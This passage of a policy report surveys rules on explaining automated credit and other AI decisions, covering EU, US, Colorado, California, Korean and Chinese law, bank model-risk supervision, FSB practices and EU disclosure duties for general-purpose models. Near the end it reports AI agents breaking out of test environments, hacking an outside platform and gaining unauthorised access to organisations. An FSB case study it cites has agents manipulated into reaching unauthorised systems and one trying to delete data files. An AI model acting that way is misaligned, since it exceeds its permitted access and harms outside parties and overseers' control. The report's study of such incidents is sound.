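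An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this did not explain the result. CK then asked another court to enforce the ruling, and that court appointed an expert to say what the company should disclose. The expert's list included the data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK got for each factor, and other scores calculated by the same rule over twelve months.

The Court of Justice took a different approach in February 2025, holding that a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step of the calculation meets this standard. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used. The Court added that it could be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

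This standard would rule out some misleading counterfactuals. The lender that required more income from women than from men would have to make clear to a woman it refused that it had used her sex, as well as tell her how much more she needed to earn.

The standard is harder to meet with a large neural network, because the explanation must be short and still describe what the model actually did, and no existing method reliably achieves both. The Court held that complexity does not excuse a company from explaining. Although the Court did not say so, a bank that cannot explain its model's refusals would therefore seem to need either a simpler model or people to make the decisions.

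Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal a trade secret, but the Court ruled that EU law does not permit such a blanket exclusion. A company that wants to protect a trade secret, or other customers' data, must now give the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the applicant may see.

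This procedure also lets someone outside the company check whether its explanation is true. CK's case shows why that matters, since the score she received contradicted the refusal. But if the company does not claim secrecy, nobody checks its explanation unless the applicant suspects that something is wrong and complains.

### Whether this is a right to an explanation

Since before the GDPR applied, lawyers had disagreed about whether it gave people a right to an explanation of a decision. In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that it did not. The GDPR explicitly mentions such a right only in Recital 71, and recitals are not binding. Earlier drafts had included the right in the binding text, but the final version left it out. The three read Articles 13 to 15 as requiring only a general description of how a system works, which a company could write before it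 made any decisions.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in the same year that this reading was too narrow. They argued that information is "meaningful" only if it helps people use their other rights, such as the right to contest a decision. They also doubted that one can separate explaining a system from explaining its decisions. For example, an applicant who knows that a lender refuses anyone whose debts exceed 40% of their income, and that their own debts are at 50%, knows why the lender refused them.

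The 2025 ruling largely supports Selbst and Powles's view. The Court found a "genuine right to an explanation" in Article 15, of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. It reasoned, much as they had, that people cannot effectively contest a decision they do not understand.

The right is limited, though, as Wachter and colleagues argued. It covers only automated decisions of the kind described in Article 22 and does not entitle anyone to see the algorithm. A short counterfactual explanation, which Wachter and Mittelstadt had recommended, may satisfy it.

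### Article 86 of the AI Act

Many lenders have a loan officer make the final decision, partly to stay outside Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 86 of the AI Act is meant for cases like this. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page covers decisions that a deployer makes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems, including those used for credit scoring, so a human decision can count. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the applicant must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

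The applicant can then ask the bank for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The bank might say that the model scored the application at 540, that officers normally refuse anything below 600, and that the officer saw no reason to make an exception. That would tell the applicant what part the model played, but not necessarily why it gave a score of 540. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the information must be good enough for people to challenge the decision effectively.

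Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. An article published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that it may therefore add little to the GDPR. The 2025 ruling strengthens that argument for fully automated refusals, because the GDPR now clearly covers them. Article 86 could still matter a great deal for decisions that people make with the help of models.

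### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Article 86 has no practical effect for now. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. The table shows the main dates as of December 2026.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI, and a duty to promote AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
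| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including Article 86 on paper |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI systems that make sexual images of children or of people who have not consented, and marking of synthetic content by systems already on sale before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) | Rules for high-risk uses such as credit scoring and hiring |
| 2 August 2028 (previously 2 August 2027) | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

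The Omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, though not Article 86 itself. In a presentation circulated as the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII* (2025), the Commission explained that until those rules apply, no system counts as high-risk, so nobody has duties under Article 86. The Commission was describing its own proposal, which had more flexible dates, but the adopted text postpones the same rules. It also postpones the duty in Article 26(11) to tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them.

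Some applicants may have to wait much longer than December 2027 for a right to an explanation, because the amended Act exempts high-risk systems already in use by then unless their design later changes significantly. A bank that installed a scoring model in November 2027 and left it unchanged could refuse people for years without having to explain its decisions under Article 86. Routine retraining could end the exemption if regulators treat it as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

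The Omnibus also weakened the literacy duty. As the Future of Privacy Forum notes in *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, firms must support the development of their staff's knowledge of AI but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. The GDPR rights have not changed, but according to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026), the wider package the Commission proposed in November 2025 would amend the GDPR too.

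### Reasons for every refusal in the United States

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons when they refuse credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, a lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. It cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

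These notices, called adverse action notices, reach people who would never think to make a request, and lenders can't avoid sending them by adding a human reviewer. But the notices can contain very little information. The official commentary on Regulation B suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and it does not require lenders to explain how a factor counted against them. For example, a lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without telling the applicant whether they have moved too often or by how much they fell short.

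The commentary also allows lenders to choose reasons in more than one way. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for debt and 15 for income. People who only just passed averaged 30 for debt and 20 for income, so compared with them the applicant fell furthest behind on debt. All applicants together averaged 32 for debt and 30 for income, so compared with them the applicant fell furthest behind on income. A lender could lawfully use either comparison and list the two reasons in either order. SHAP explanations also depend on the choice of comparison group.

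The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, applied these rules to AI in circulars published in 2022 and 2023. It said that lenders using complex algorithms must still give specific and accurate reasons, and cannot simply tick the nearest reason on a sample form. A circular is only the bureau's reading of the law, and the bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025. Lenders would still have to give specific reasons without these two circulars, because the Act and Regulation B require it.

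### Colorado and California

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, then replaced it before it took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) reports that the governor signed the new version on 14 May 2026. It covers technology that "materially influences" important decisions about consumers, including those about loans. The law could cover a score that a loan officer merely takes into account, so it may apply more broadly than Article 22 of the GDPR.

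A Colorado law gives companies 30 days after an adverse outcome to describe in plain language the role that automated decision-making technology played, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. The consumer can have incorrect data corrected and ask for meaningful human review. But the law exempts many of the industries likely to use the technology, and consumers cannot sue under it, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout* (2026). Until 2030, companies will usually have 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement, according to the Taiwanese site Yam News.

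The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it. The detailed rules were still in draft at a public hearing in late October. The attorney general's office has said it will concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations". The US Chamber of Commerce objects that this statement doesn't bind the office, and asks for at least twelve months to comply (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). EPIC and other consumer groups want stronger rules.

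California's rules on automated decisions start to apply on the same day. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in important decisions. Businesses must give notice before using it, usually let people opt out, and explain on request how it worked in their case. But as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC*, the rules belong to a privacy law of limited scope, so many automated systems may not be covered. The law excludes personal data already covered by federal financial privacy law, including most of the data a bank collects for a loan. So someone refused a loan in California will still depend mainly on the federal notice.

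### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and treats loan screening as "high-impact" AI. Businesses that offer such AI must tell users about it in advance. They must also have a plan for explaining its results, the main criteria behind them and, in outline, its training data, but only as far as technically feasible. That qualification could excuse a bank whose model nobody can explain, whereas the EU's court rejected complexity as an excuse.

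The Korean duties mostly protect users of AI products, and an applicant may never use the bank's scoring system directly. The applicant can rely instead on the Personal Information Protection Act, which since March 2024 has let people ask for an explanation of fully automated decisions.

China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms were written mainly for online platforms. A platform must tell users that it uses such algorithms, publish their basic principles, purpose and main workings, and let users switch off personalised recommendations. It must also give users an explanation if an algorithm significantly affects their rights. Platforms that could sway public opinion have to file details of their algorithms with the internet regulator, which gives the state far more information than users get. Someone refused a loan would more likely use China's Personal Information Protection Law of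 2021, which allows people to demand an explanation of automated decisions that have a major impact on them.

| Law | Trigger | What people are told | Who may ask | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Solely automated decision with serious effects | Procedure and principles actually applied to their data | The person affected | €20 million or 4% of global turnover, whichever is higher | May 2018 |
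| AI Act, Article 86 | Decision based on a high-risk system's output | The system's role and the decision's main elements | The person affected | Mostly left to member states | August 2026 on paper, December 2027 in practice |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Any refusal of credit | Specific principal reasons | Nobody has to ask for the notice, though some lenders give reasons only on request | Actual damages, plus up to $10,000 in punitive damages in an individual case | 1970s |
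| Colorado's 2026 law | Technology materially influences an adverse decision | Its role, in plain language | Automatic, with more on request | $20,000 per violation | January 2027 |
| California's rules | Technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement | Notice beforehand, logic and outcome afterwards | Automatic notice, explanation on request | About $8,000 per intentional violation | January 2027 |
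| South Korea's AI Basic Act | High-impact AI | Notice of its use, and results and criteria where feasible | Notice goes to users automatically | 30 million won (about $20,000) | January 2026 |
| China's recommendation rules | Platform uses recommendation algorithms | Basic principles, purpose and main workings | Public notice, with explanation if rights are significantly affected | 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) in most cases | March 2022 |

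### Can individual rights reveal a pattern?

These laws mostly require decisions to be explained to one person at a time, but bias usually shows up only across many people. Refused applicants could sometimes detect it by pooling their letters. In the example of the lender that sets a higher bar for women, suppose a woman and a man both score £24,000 on its measure of income minus half their debts. The lender truthfully tells her that she was £4,000 short and him that he was £1,000 short. Comparing their two letters would be enough to expose the rule.

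Pooling works much less well when the lender applies the same rule to everyone but the rule affects groups differently. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply, and the lender refuses 300 of the women and 200 of the men. If all 500 people refused shared their letters, they would find that 60% of the letters went to women. But they would find the same percentage if 1,200 women and 800 men had applied and the lender had refused a quarter of each group. They couldn't tell the two cases apart from the letters, because the people who got loans have no reason to share theirs.

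In 2018, a German campaign called OpenSCHUFA tried pooling people's credit records. It asked people to request their free records from the credit agency SCHUFA and donate them, and journalists analysed a few thousand. They found people whom the agency rated as risky although their records contained nothing negative. The volunteers were not a representative sample, so the project could not measure how common such ratings were.

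Authorities are better placed to see the whole pattern. Data protection authorities can already demand any information they need from a company. Under the amended AI Act, equality bodies can get a system's documentation through the authority that supervises the market, although providers of credit-scoring systems do not have to produce most of it until December 2027. The Act also lets banks use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to test their models for bias when no other data would suffice. However, the Omnibus does not require a bank that only deploys a model to run such tests.

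The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, an older American law, makes public some of the information that the letters lack. It requires larger mortgage lenders to report each application, including the applicant's race and sex and whether the lender approved it. Anyone can download an anonymised version of the data and compare refusal rates. The data include the names of the main automated underwriting systems that lenders used, so researchers can look for patterns across lenders that use the same system. However, a lender's own model is listed only as an internal system, and most other kinds of loan have no equivalent public record.

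## What must firms be able to explain to supervisors and professional users?

A bank's supervisor can demand far more information than a refused applicant can. Supervisors in several countries expect a bank to know which models it uses, how each one works, who has checked it and whether it still performs well. Many of these expectations, which fall under model risk management, took shape before banks used large neural networks and assume that somebody at the bank can explain why a model works.

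### Taking a neural network through the process

Suppose a bank's scorecard adds up points for income, debts and past repayments, and the bank wants to replace it with a neural network that predicts defaults better. The bank first enters the network in its inventory, which lists the owner, uses and known limits of every model it has. The entry needs only these facts, so the bank can complete it even if it can't explain how the network reaches its predictions.

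The bank then rates how risky the model is. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the usual factors are how much depends on the model, how complex it is, how uncertain its inputs and assumptions are, and how it might affect customers. A network that decides on loans is likely to get a high risk rating, so the bank has to check it more often and more thoroughly. The rules therefore make explainability matter most for the models that lack it, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find somewhat ironic. Closer checks are still sensible for a complicated model that makes important decisions, but they may not explain those decisions.

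The first difficulty is documentation, which must cover the model's theory, assumptions, logic and limitations. For the scorecard, a developer at the bank can write that applicants lose 30 points if their debts exceed 40% of their income, because such people have defaulted more often. For the network, the developer can describe the training data, the design and the test results, but cannot give a comparable account of the logic.

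Next, people who did not build the model have to validate it. Guidance that American regulators issued in 2011 divided this work into checking that the design makes sense (conceptual soundness), comparing predictions with what happened (outcomes analysis), and monitoring the model in use. The network can pass outcomes analysis without any explanation, for example if it predicted that 3% of a group of borrowers would default and 3% did. But a validator can't judge the soundness of assumptions that nobody can state. Outcomes analysis can't make up for this, because past outcomes only show how the model did under past conditions. A validator who can read the scorecard can ask whether each rule would still hold in a recession.

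Once the network is in use, the bank monitors it. If defaults rise to 5% when the network predicted 3%, the bank knows something is wrong but may not know what to repair. Some guidelines also set out a process for approving changes to a model, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that nobody has settled what counts as a change when a model updates itself as new data arrive. A bank whose model updated nightly would need 365 approvals a year if every update counted, but if none did, the model could drift far from the version the validator approved.

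### Rules that assume explainability without naming it

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed six guidelines from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Only a couple mentioned explainability, but many provisions across the six depend on it. Under many of the guidelines, for instance, a bank's directors should understand its models well enough to challenge them. The 2011 American guidance called for staff who use a model to be able to question its assumptions when its results make no sense.

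These guidelines usually concentrate on models that calculate regulatory capital, the shareholders' money that a bank must have to absorb losses. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, warned in 2001 that a "black box" that staff did not understand well would give no confidence in a bank's estimates. Its rules also require a model's projections to be "plausible and intuitive". Dutch regulators have noted that an AI model's results can fail this test and still be the better estimate, so the rule can exclude a good model. The rule does not exclude machine learning altogether, since the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo has used it to calculate capital for credit risk.

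Validation is harder still when a bank buys the model, because the supplier may refuse to explain how it works or what data went into it. The 2011 American guidance let banks compensate by relying more on comparisons with other models and on sensitivity analysis, in which they change the inputs and observe the effect on the output. Japan's guidance allows validation based on the best information available. These concessions are realistic, but they mean a bank may examine a purchased model less deeply than one it built itself.

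Language model outputs can also be harder to check than predictions. A bank can eventually compare a default prediction with what the borrower did, but a loan file may have no single correct summary to check a generated one against. The Monetary Authority of Singapore found in 2024 that banks also lacked established methods for explaining generated outputs or assessing their fairness.

### Accepting less explanation for better predictions

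Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose that supervisors openly accept a trade-off between explainability and performance. A firm could use a complex model that falls somewhat short of the required explainability standard if it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. The firm would have to show this across scenarios with very different inputs.

That condition could rule out many candidates. Suppose the network misjudges 7% of borrowers in an ordinary year and the scorecard misjudges 8%, but when the bank tests both on data from a recession, the network misjudges 15% and the scorecard 12%. The network then has no unambiguous advantage, because it is less accurate in a recession, when the bank most needs accuracy.

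A firm that got such a waiver would need safeguards, such as frequent tests that the model's results are stable, continuous monitoring, better control of its data, more human oversight, and circuit breakers that stop the model in extreme conditions. For the most important uses, it would have to be ready to withdraw the model quickly.

Some of these safeguards are weaker than they sound. A stability test detects a model that gives the same applicant different answers, but a consistently unfair model would pass. Human oversight is a doubtful substitute for an explanation, because clinicians in the JAMA trial followed a biased model even when its explanations showed the bias. Circuit breakers protect a single bank, but could deepen a crisis if many banks used them on the same day.

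Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest allowing complex models in capital calculations only for certain types of loan, or applying a stricter output floor. An output floor limits how far a bank can reduce its required capital by using its own model. Under the Basel III standards, the bank's risk-weighted assets (its loans and investments, adjusted for risk) cannot fall below 72.5% of what a standard formula gives.

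Suppose the standard formula gives £600 million and the bank's neural network gives £300 million. The minimum capital is 8% of the figure used. The table applies the floor to this one set of loans, although the real floor applies to the whole bank. The 85% floor is only an illustration.

| Rule | Risk-weighted assets | Minimum capital |
|---|---|---|
| Standard formula | £600 million | £48.0 million |
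| Neural network, no floor | £300 million | £24.0 million |
| Neural network, 72.5% floor | £435 million | £34.8 million |
| Neural network, 85% floor | £510 million | £40.8 million |

The stricter floor still lets the bank save £7.2 million by using a better model, and it limits the harm a bad model can do. It works even if nobody at the bank or the supervisor understands the network. But it guards only against estimates that are too low, and it doesn't help an applicant whom the network wrongly refuses.

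### The Financial Stability Board's twelve practices

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) reached a similar position in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a consultation report published on 10 June 2026 that offers financial firms a menu of 12 practices. The eighth is to understand how explainable different kinds of AI are and, where appropriate and feasible, to adopt the more explainable kind or consider compensating controls. The FSB uses "explainability" to mean how far people can understand the way a system turns inputs into outputs, which includes much of what the BIS paper calls interpretability.

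The FSB thinks a less explainable model may be justified for detecting some kinds of fraud if it predicts much better, but that lending and insurance decisions may need more explanation because they can greatly affect customers. If a firm's controls cannot reduce the risk to a level it accepts, it should consider a more explainable model or no AI at all, even if the replacement performs worse. The BIS paper stresses the benefits of better predictions more, but the two approaches would probably lead to the same decision on most actual models.

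The report also warns firms against relying on one explanation method, and suggests combining two or more where appropriate. If methods such as SHAP and LIME disagreed, this would alert the firm to a problem, though agreement would be weaker evidence that there was none. For AI agents, the FSB wants firms to look at intermediate steps as well as the final output, for example by keeping logs of what an agent did. A log of the files an agent opened and the commands it ran is more reliable than the agent's own account of its reasons, although it does not reveal those reasons.

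On transparency, the FSB suggests that firms tell directors, supervisors and customers about matters such as a system's permitted and prohibited uses, its limitations, how the developer built it and, if available, its training data, adjusting the detail to each audience. It suggests that firms might tell customers about their use of AI when a customer is talking to a chatbot or when AI could materially influence a decision about the customer, but it does not expect them to do so in every case.

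Banks and their trade associations had until 22 July to respond. The Global Financial Markets Association, which represents large financial firms, broadly agreed with the practices but objected to them and the case studies becoming prescriptive (GFMA, 2026). A bank might fear that an examiner will treat a voluntary example as a checklist. The law firm Skadden gives that fear some support in *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026). It expects the practices to influence how supervisors behave and advises firms to compare their own arrangements with them.

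The final report came out on 15 October. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), it kept the 12 practices, which remain voluntary, and added material on AI agents, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers. The report's advice on explainability is much the same as in June. In one of its case studies, a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate AI agents into trying to reach unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files. Strict access limits would have helped the insurer more than an explanation of the agents' behaviour after the event.

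According to the law firm Orrick (2026), the FSB did not develop the practices to address the risks of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models), although some of the practices would help with those risks too.

### What national supervisors ask for

In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators replaced the 2011 American guidance with a shorter text that they consider most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The new text excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. It still covers a neural network that only produces a credit score, but not a language model that drafts a recommendation on the same loan. The bank must still manage the language model's risks under its general duties, with less guidance on how to do so.

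Canada's financial regulator, OSFI, by contrast, published the final version of Guideline E-23 in September 2025, when the BIS paper still listed it as a draft. The guideline explicitly covers AI and applies to insurers as well as banks.

| Country | Guidance | Firms covered | Status | Treatment of AI or explainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Interagency guidance on model risk management | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | Revised April 2026 | Leaves out generative AI and agents |
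| Canada | Guideline E-23 | Federally regulated banks and insurers | Final, applies from May 2027 | Covers AI; the 2023 draft asked validators to ensure that those concerned could understand a model |
| United Kingdom | Prudential Regulation Authority's model risk principles | Banks that use their own models to calculate capital | In force since May 2024 | Counts a lack of explainability as part of a model's complexity |
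| Singapore | Guidelines on AI risk management | All financial institutions | Proposed November 2025 | Would require an inventory of AI uses, risk ratings and controls that include explainability |

In October 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority's *AI in financial services* (2026) gave British firms examples of good and poor practice that the regulator had found through its supervision, contact with industry and testing programmes. The examples are meant to help firms apply existing rules, according to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026).

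Because of these differences, an international bank that uses a language model to recommend loan decisions would have to put it through the full process in Canada from May 2027, while its American branch could decide how much of that process to apply. The bank may well follow the stricter rules everywhere to avoid running two systems, but a lender that operates only in the United States would not have that reason to follow them.

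### What the loan officer and the doctor are told

Supervisors usually deal with a firm's managers and validators, but other rules concern the people who work with a system's output. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough "to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The rule will apply to credit scoring from December 2027.

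The provider must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances in which it could cause harm, and the measures for human oversight. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover how well the system works for particular groups. A loan officer could learn from them that the model is less accurate for self-employed applicants, which a list of the factors behind one score would not show.

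Article 13 is less demanding about explanations. The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable". A provider could argue that it has little to describe if its system can't provide much of this information. The general duty to let deployers interpret the output is stronger, and regulators or courts will have to decide how much it requires when the system is a neural network.

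The article should help most with purchased models, which banks find hardest to validate. A validator who has the supplier's accuracy figures for self-employed borrowers can check them against the bank's own records. But a bank that builds a scoring model for its own use is both provider and deployer, so it writes the instructions for itself. The information also goes to the bank, so loan officers can benefit only if the bank passes it on.

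The United States has a similar rule for hospitals. Since January 2025, developers of government-certified health records software have had to let users see 31 pieces of information about any predictive model they supply with it. These include the model's purpose, unsuitable uses, training data and accuracy, how the developer tried to make it fair, and how it was tested on outside data. Hospitals lacked much of this information when they began using Epic's sepsis model.

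A developer may leave some fields empty, including the one on outside testing, if the software shows that the information is missing. This is still useful because a hospital that sees the blank knows it needs to run its own test, though the rule doesn't require anyone to run one. A doctor with a patient to treat is unlikely to read 31 entries, so the hospital committee that chooses the software is a more realistic audience.

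The rule may not last, because in December 2025 the US health department proposed removing these requirements as part of a wider effort to cut regulation. Hospitals could still ask suppliers for the same information in their contracts, but a small hospital has less bargaining power than a large chain.

### Thirty sound validations of one faulty model

Almost all these rules apply to each firm separately, so a flaw that many firms share can be too small for any one of them to notice. Suppose thirty banks buy the same credit model, which predicts that 4% of newly self-employed borrowers will default within a year, when the true figure is 6%. Each bank has lent to 200 such people.

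Each bank expects 8 defaults and typically sees about 12. Even if the model were sound, a bank would see 12 or more by chance about one time in ten, so a validator who noticed the difference could reasonably let it pass. The thirty banks together have 6,000 borrowers, with 240 expected defaults and about 360 actual ones. If defaults are independent, chance would normally move the total by only about 15 either way, so a gap of 120 is overwhelming evidence that the model is faulty. In a recession many people default together, and the supervisor would have to allow for that before concluding that the model is at fault.

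None of the thirty validators has done anything wrong. The missing ingredient is a way to combine results from different banks.

Risk ratings can also hide the problem. A bank rates a model by its importance to that bank, and supervisors scale their demands to each firm's size. *Fed's Bowman pushes for lighter-touch AI oversight at smaller firms* (Randall, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, called for lighter oversight of smaller institutions. The argument for this is good, since a small lender cannot afford a large validation team. But if three hundred lenders with $1 billion of loans each all use one supplier's model, that model could get less scrutiny than one used by a single bank with $300 billion of loans. Supervisors could control the risk and still spare the small lenders this work if they examined the supplier once on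 behalf of them all.

The FSB's twelfth practice is for firms to consider supply chain concentration. A firm can respond by arranging a backup supplier, but it cannot see whether its competitors have chosen the same backup, or whether the backup makes the same errors as the main supplier.

Some authorities have begun to collect information across firms. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms to keep registers of their contracts with technology suppliers. In November 2025, European supervisors used these registers to name 19 critical suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, which they now oversee directly. Combining records from individual firms can therefore reveal a shared dependence. But the registers only describe contracts, so supervisors can't use them to find out which version of a model scored which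 loans.

Supervisors could get closer by asking banks to use the same identifier for the same model in their inventories and to report its errors in a common format. The European Central Bank already collects loan-by-loan data on lending to companies. If each record also named the model used in the lending decision, the ECB could run the test on the self-employed borrowers for many business loans, but it would need similar data on households to cover the rest. Banks would have to report more, and the ECB would have to protect a sensitive database.

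The BIS Innovation Hub's Project Noor is trying to give supervisors their own tools for examining banks' models. The Hub's Hong Kong centre is developing a prototype with the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Saudi Central Bank. The prototype is meant to show which factors influenced a decision and how sensitive the decision is to changes, and to test the model's robustness. This would make supervisors less dependent on explanations chosen by a bank or its supplier, though the tools may share the weaknesses of existing explanation methods. A supervisor could also run the same tests on the same invented applicants at thirty banks and compare the results without waiting years for loans to default.

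## What must developers of general-purpose models disclose?

A bank that builds a lending assistant on a rented language model can test the assistant, but those tests won't show what data the model's developer used or what the developer found when it checked the model for dangerous abilities. The EU, California and New York have passed laws that make developers disclose some of this. Regulators receive most of the information, companies that build on the models get some, and the public gets less. Almost none of it explains why a model produced a particular output.

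### What every developer owes in the EU

Article 53 of the AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists four duties. A provider must document how it trained and tested the model, and give this technical documentation to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, if they ask for it. It must give a separate set of information to companies that want to build the model into their own systems. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the content it used for training, which is the only one of these documents that Article 53 requires it to make public.

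Open-source developers who publish their model's parameters and architecture do not have to produce the first two sets of documents, unless the model poses a systemic risk as the Act defines it. The exemption is generous, because a bank can download a model's parameters and still not learn how the developer tested the model. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

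Under Article 53, the developer of a general-purpose model must provide information to the software company that builds a lending tool with it, but not directly to the bank that buys the finished tool. From December 2027, the software company must write instructions for the bank.

### The model documentation form

Most large developers intend to meet these duties by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

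The code's *Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) comes with a form for developers to fill in, the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which marks who may see each item. Companies that build on the model should get the items meant for them without asking, while authorities have to request theirs and give a legal basis.

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
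|---|---|---|---|
| Intended or prohibited uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Broad types of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters | To two significant figures | As a range | As a range |
| How the developer looked for bias in the training data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reasons for key design choices in training | Yes | Yes | No |
| Computing power used for training | To two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
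| Hardware and software needed to run the model | No | No | Yes |

The maker of a lending tool would probably find the answer about bias more useful than anything else in the table, but the form reserves it for authorities. Even authorities may learn little from it, since the recommended length is 200 words. The form also has no field for error rates. Article 53 does require enough information for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, and the chapter lets software companies ask for more and normally get an answer within 14 days, but they have to know what to ask.

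The "decision rationale" item on the form covers the decisions that engineers made while training the model, not the model's own decisions.

### Extra duties for the most capable models

Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. In their statement on the safety chapter of the European Commission's code, the experts who led the chapter's drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be covered. But they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

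That chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), calls for two main documents. The first is a framework that describes how a company decides whether a risk is acceptable and which safeguards it will add as its models improve. The second is a Model Report, which applies the framework to one model. It must justify releasing the model, give the results of all relevant tests, and describe the limits of the safeguards.

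The report must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that the AI Office can interpret the scores. If a model misbehaves in one test run out of a hundred, five samples have only about a 5% chance (1 − 0.99⁵) of including an example. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and would need them to have a good chance of finding rare misbehavior.

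| Document | What the AI Office gets | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Full text within five business days of the company approving it | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Model Report | Full text by the day of release, with updates usually every six months for the most capable models | A summary, on the same condition |
| Serious incident report | First report within 2 to 15 days | Nothing required |

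The AI Office may accept a Model Report up to 15 business days late if the company acts in good faith and sends an interim version. Companies may redact the full report only where national security law requires it, but can remove trade secrets and sensitive safety details from the public summary.

There are good reasons to keep some of this confidential. A detailed account of how a model helped testers plan a cyber attack could help a real attacker, and companies may be franker with a regulator than with their competitors. But confidentiality means the public must rely on the regulator to read the reports and act on them. In 2025, the chairs who drafted the safety chapter called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and worried that nobody there had the job of following the latest developments in AI.

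The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm. A company has two days to report that its model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm, such as damage to someone's health. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. Reports go to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities.

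### The Commission's first inquiries

The duties on providers of general-purpose models had applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, test models itself, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The first inquiries concern AI agents that broke out of test environments. OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic said that Claude had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. According to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the Office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen,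 said its first requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027. As of 6 December, the Commission had said only that it was assessing the two companies' replies.

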